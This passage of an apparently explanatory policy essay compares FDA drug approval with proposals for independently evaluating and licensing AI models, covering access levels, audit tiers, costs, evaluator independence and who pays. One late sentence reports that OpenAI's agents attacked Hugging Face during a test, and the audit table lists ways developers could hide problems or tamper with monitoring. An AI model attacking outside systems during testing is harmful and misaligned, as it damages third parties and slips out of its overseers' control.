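| AL3 | Examine all the internal workings | Full test reports and transcripts of attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Patient-level data |

The additional access at AL2 makes tests more informative. Evaluators can see the probability the model gives each possible next word, which lets them estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer without asking the same question thousands of times. They can also train the model on their own examples to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

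Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for a minor update, while AL3 may suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. They also note that the EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, much longer than outside evaluators usually get.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits that would cover AI companies as well as their models. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

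| Level | Duration | What auditors could examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of test logs, records of incidents and decisions, interviews with staff | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
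| 3 | Several years | Any system, record or decision, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Also the computer hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 is closest to the FDA's review of Pfizer's trial. Auditors would repeat a sample of the company's tests, much as FDA staff ran their own analyses and inspected a sample of sites. They would also check that the model they examined was the one customers used. These checks should catch a developer that published only its best results. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic had some features of level 2.

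Kalkar and colleagues focus more on the terms under which independent verification organisations would work. Before testing, an organisation would record the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence it needed, much as in a trial protocol, and it would have to justify any later changes. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. Evaluators could return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", so a company could not get a better result by withholding records.

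Under this plan, the company and the body that licenses evaluators would receive the full report. A regulator or court would see the report if the company had to correct something, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. Officials might therefore see the evidence only when evaluators had found a problem, unless the licensing body was part of the government.

### Secrets, experts and delay

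AI developers have a stronger case for secrecy than drug companies do. A leak of trial data could harm participants' privacy and help competitors, but a stolen AI model could be dangerous because the thief could run it without safeguards. Even the word probabilities available at AL2 can help someone work out a model's size and design.

Evaluators can, however, test a model without taking a copy away, by working at the company's offices or through software that keeps the model on the company's servers. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies planning a merger already share secrets with "clean teams", people they keep out of decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. More advanced software lets an evaluator run tests without revealing them to the developer or seeing the model directly. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small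 systems that were not in commercial use.

Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators often share social circles and ideas about risk with the companies' staff, so they may overlook the same things. They recommend training and certifying evaluators, and barring them from assessing any company in which they or their immediate family own shares. Those measures would take years to produce a workforce like the one in banking, where US government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

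Delay is also a fair objection. Twenty working days is four weeks, a large part of the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The developer may also change the model during that time, so that evaluators test a different version from the one released. One answer is to reserve long evaluations for large advances. Another is to follow the rolling reviews of 2020 and let evaluators start on early versions, then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

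### Who should pay?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities. If one agency refused a top rating, a bank could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues worry that AI developers who choose and pay their own evaluators will create the same problem.

They prefer a model closer to the FDA's. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the agency's reviews. This is much safer than the rating agencies' arrangement because a company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't take its application to a rival American regulator. The agency's rejection letters also show that paying the fee doesn't guarantee approval.

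They do not show whether the fees make the FDA more lenient in close cases. An agency that relies on an industry's money may gradually come to share its priorities, especially speed. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates targets with the industry for how quickly it will review applications. Faster reviews can help patients as well as companies, but they leave less time to investigate suspected problems.

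For AI, Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither the evaluators nor the companies would help govern it. Evaluators also couldn't sell advice to companies they assess. This would remove their most obvious incentive to please a developer, but making companies pay would probably require a law.

### Should there be an FDA for AI?

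In October 2026, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for AI companies to convince a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them. He said that a drug company has to do about $1 billion of work to persuade the FDA, and that a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

Others had already made similar proposals. *Certified Safe* (2024) urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation and begin preparing for it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "release gate" at which regulators could accept a model, reject it, or ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

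Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares today's AI industry to the trade in fake medicines. In 1916 the US government fined Clark Stanley $20 after its chemists found that his snake oil was mostly mineral oil. This case supports independent testing more than it supports licensing, because the law Stanley broke regulated labels, and the chemists tested his product after he had sold it to the public. Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe before sale until 1938.

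Alan al-Qareh, an AI analyst, told Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي* that drug-style licensing would be a disaster for start-ups. He argued that a drug takes ten years to reach patients, whereas a model is out of date in six months, and that only the largest companies could afford $1 billion of compliance. He would instead require developers to buy insurance and pay for the harm they cause.

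His figures exaggerate the likely burden. Development and trials take up most of a drug's ten years, and the FDA took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's emergency application. AI testers need not wait months for volunteers to fall ill, and even the most demanding audits in Brundage and colleagues' proposal would cost far less than $1 billion. Belfield would regulate only models trained with very large amounts of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups. That exemption could become a loophole if smaller developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

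Insurance makes sense for ordinary harms, but an insurer probably couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Countries can also use both approaches. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation often exists alongside other kinds of regulation, and drug companies already face both the FDA and lawsuits.

The Cato Institute objects that a licensing agency could fall under the industry's influence or punish companies the government dislikes. It considers this especially dangerous for AI because models produce speech. Yet it thinks even an FDA-style process would be more predictable than the White House's current approach, since Congress would set the agency's powers and companies could challenge its reasons. Hatheway also criticises the White House, but for doing too little, arguing that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

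A more basic doubt is whether AI has endpoints worth basing a licence on, though some products clearly do. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. A program that reads X-rays has a definite purpose, so a regulator can count how often it misses a tumour.

Even then, the result may not apply everywhere. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette (*AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, 2026) that medical AI can perform very differently from one hospital to another. He thinks the full FDA process would often be too slow and expensive for it, but he wants regulation of products that carry medium or high risks.

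A model like Claude or GPT has thousands of uses, so no single efficacy figure could cover them. A regulator could more plausibly set limits in advance for a few specific dangers, such as how much the model helps a novice make a biological weapon. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI still lacked a rigorous science of evaluation, so a regulator that set such limits today might be enforcing precise numbers that mean little.

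A licence to release a model would also come too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while customers were using them. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* reports that Hinton is particularly worried about AI helping researchers to build better AI, which can happen entirely inside a company. Drug regulators deal with early risks by requiring companies to get permission before they first give an experimental drug to people. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve large training runs in advance, and Carpenter and Ezell think unreported runs could be easier to detect because they use so much computing power.

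Regulators would also need to keep checking AI models after release, and the FDA's record on this is not encouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Few AI models stay on the market that long, so a regulator would have to demand the results much sooner.
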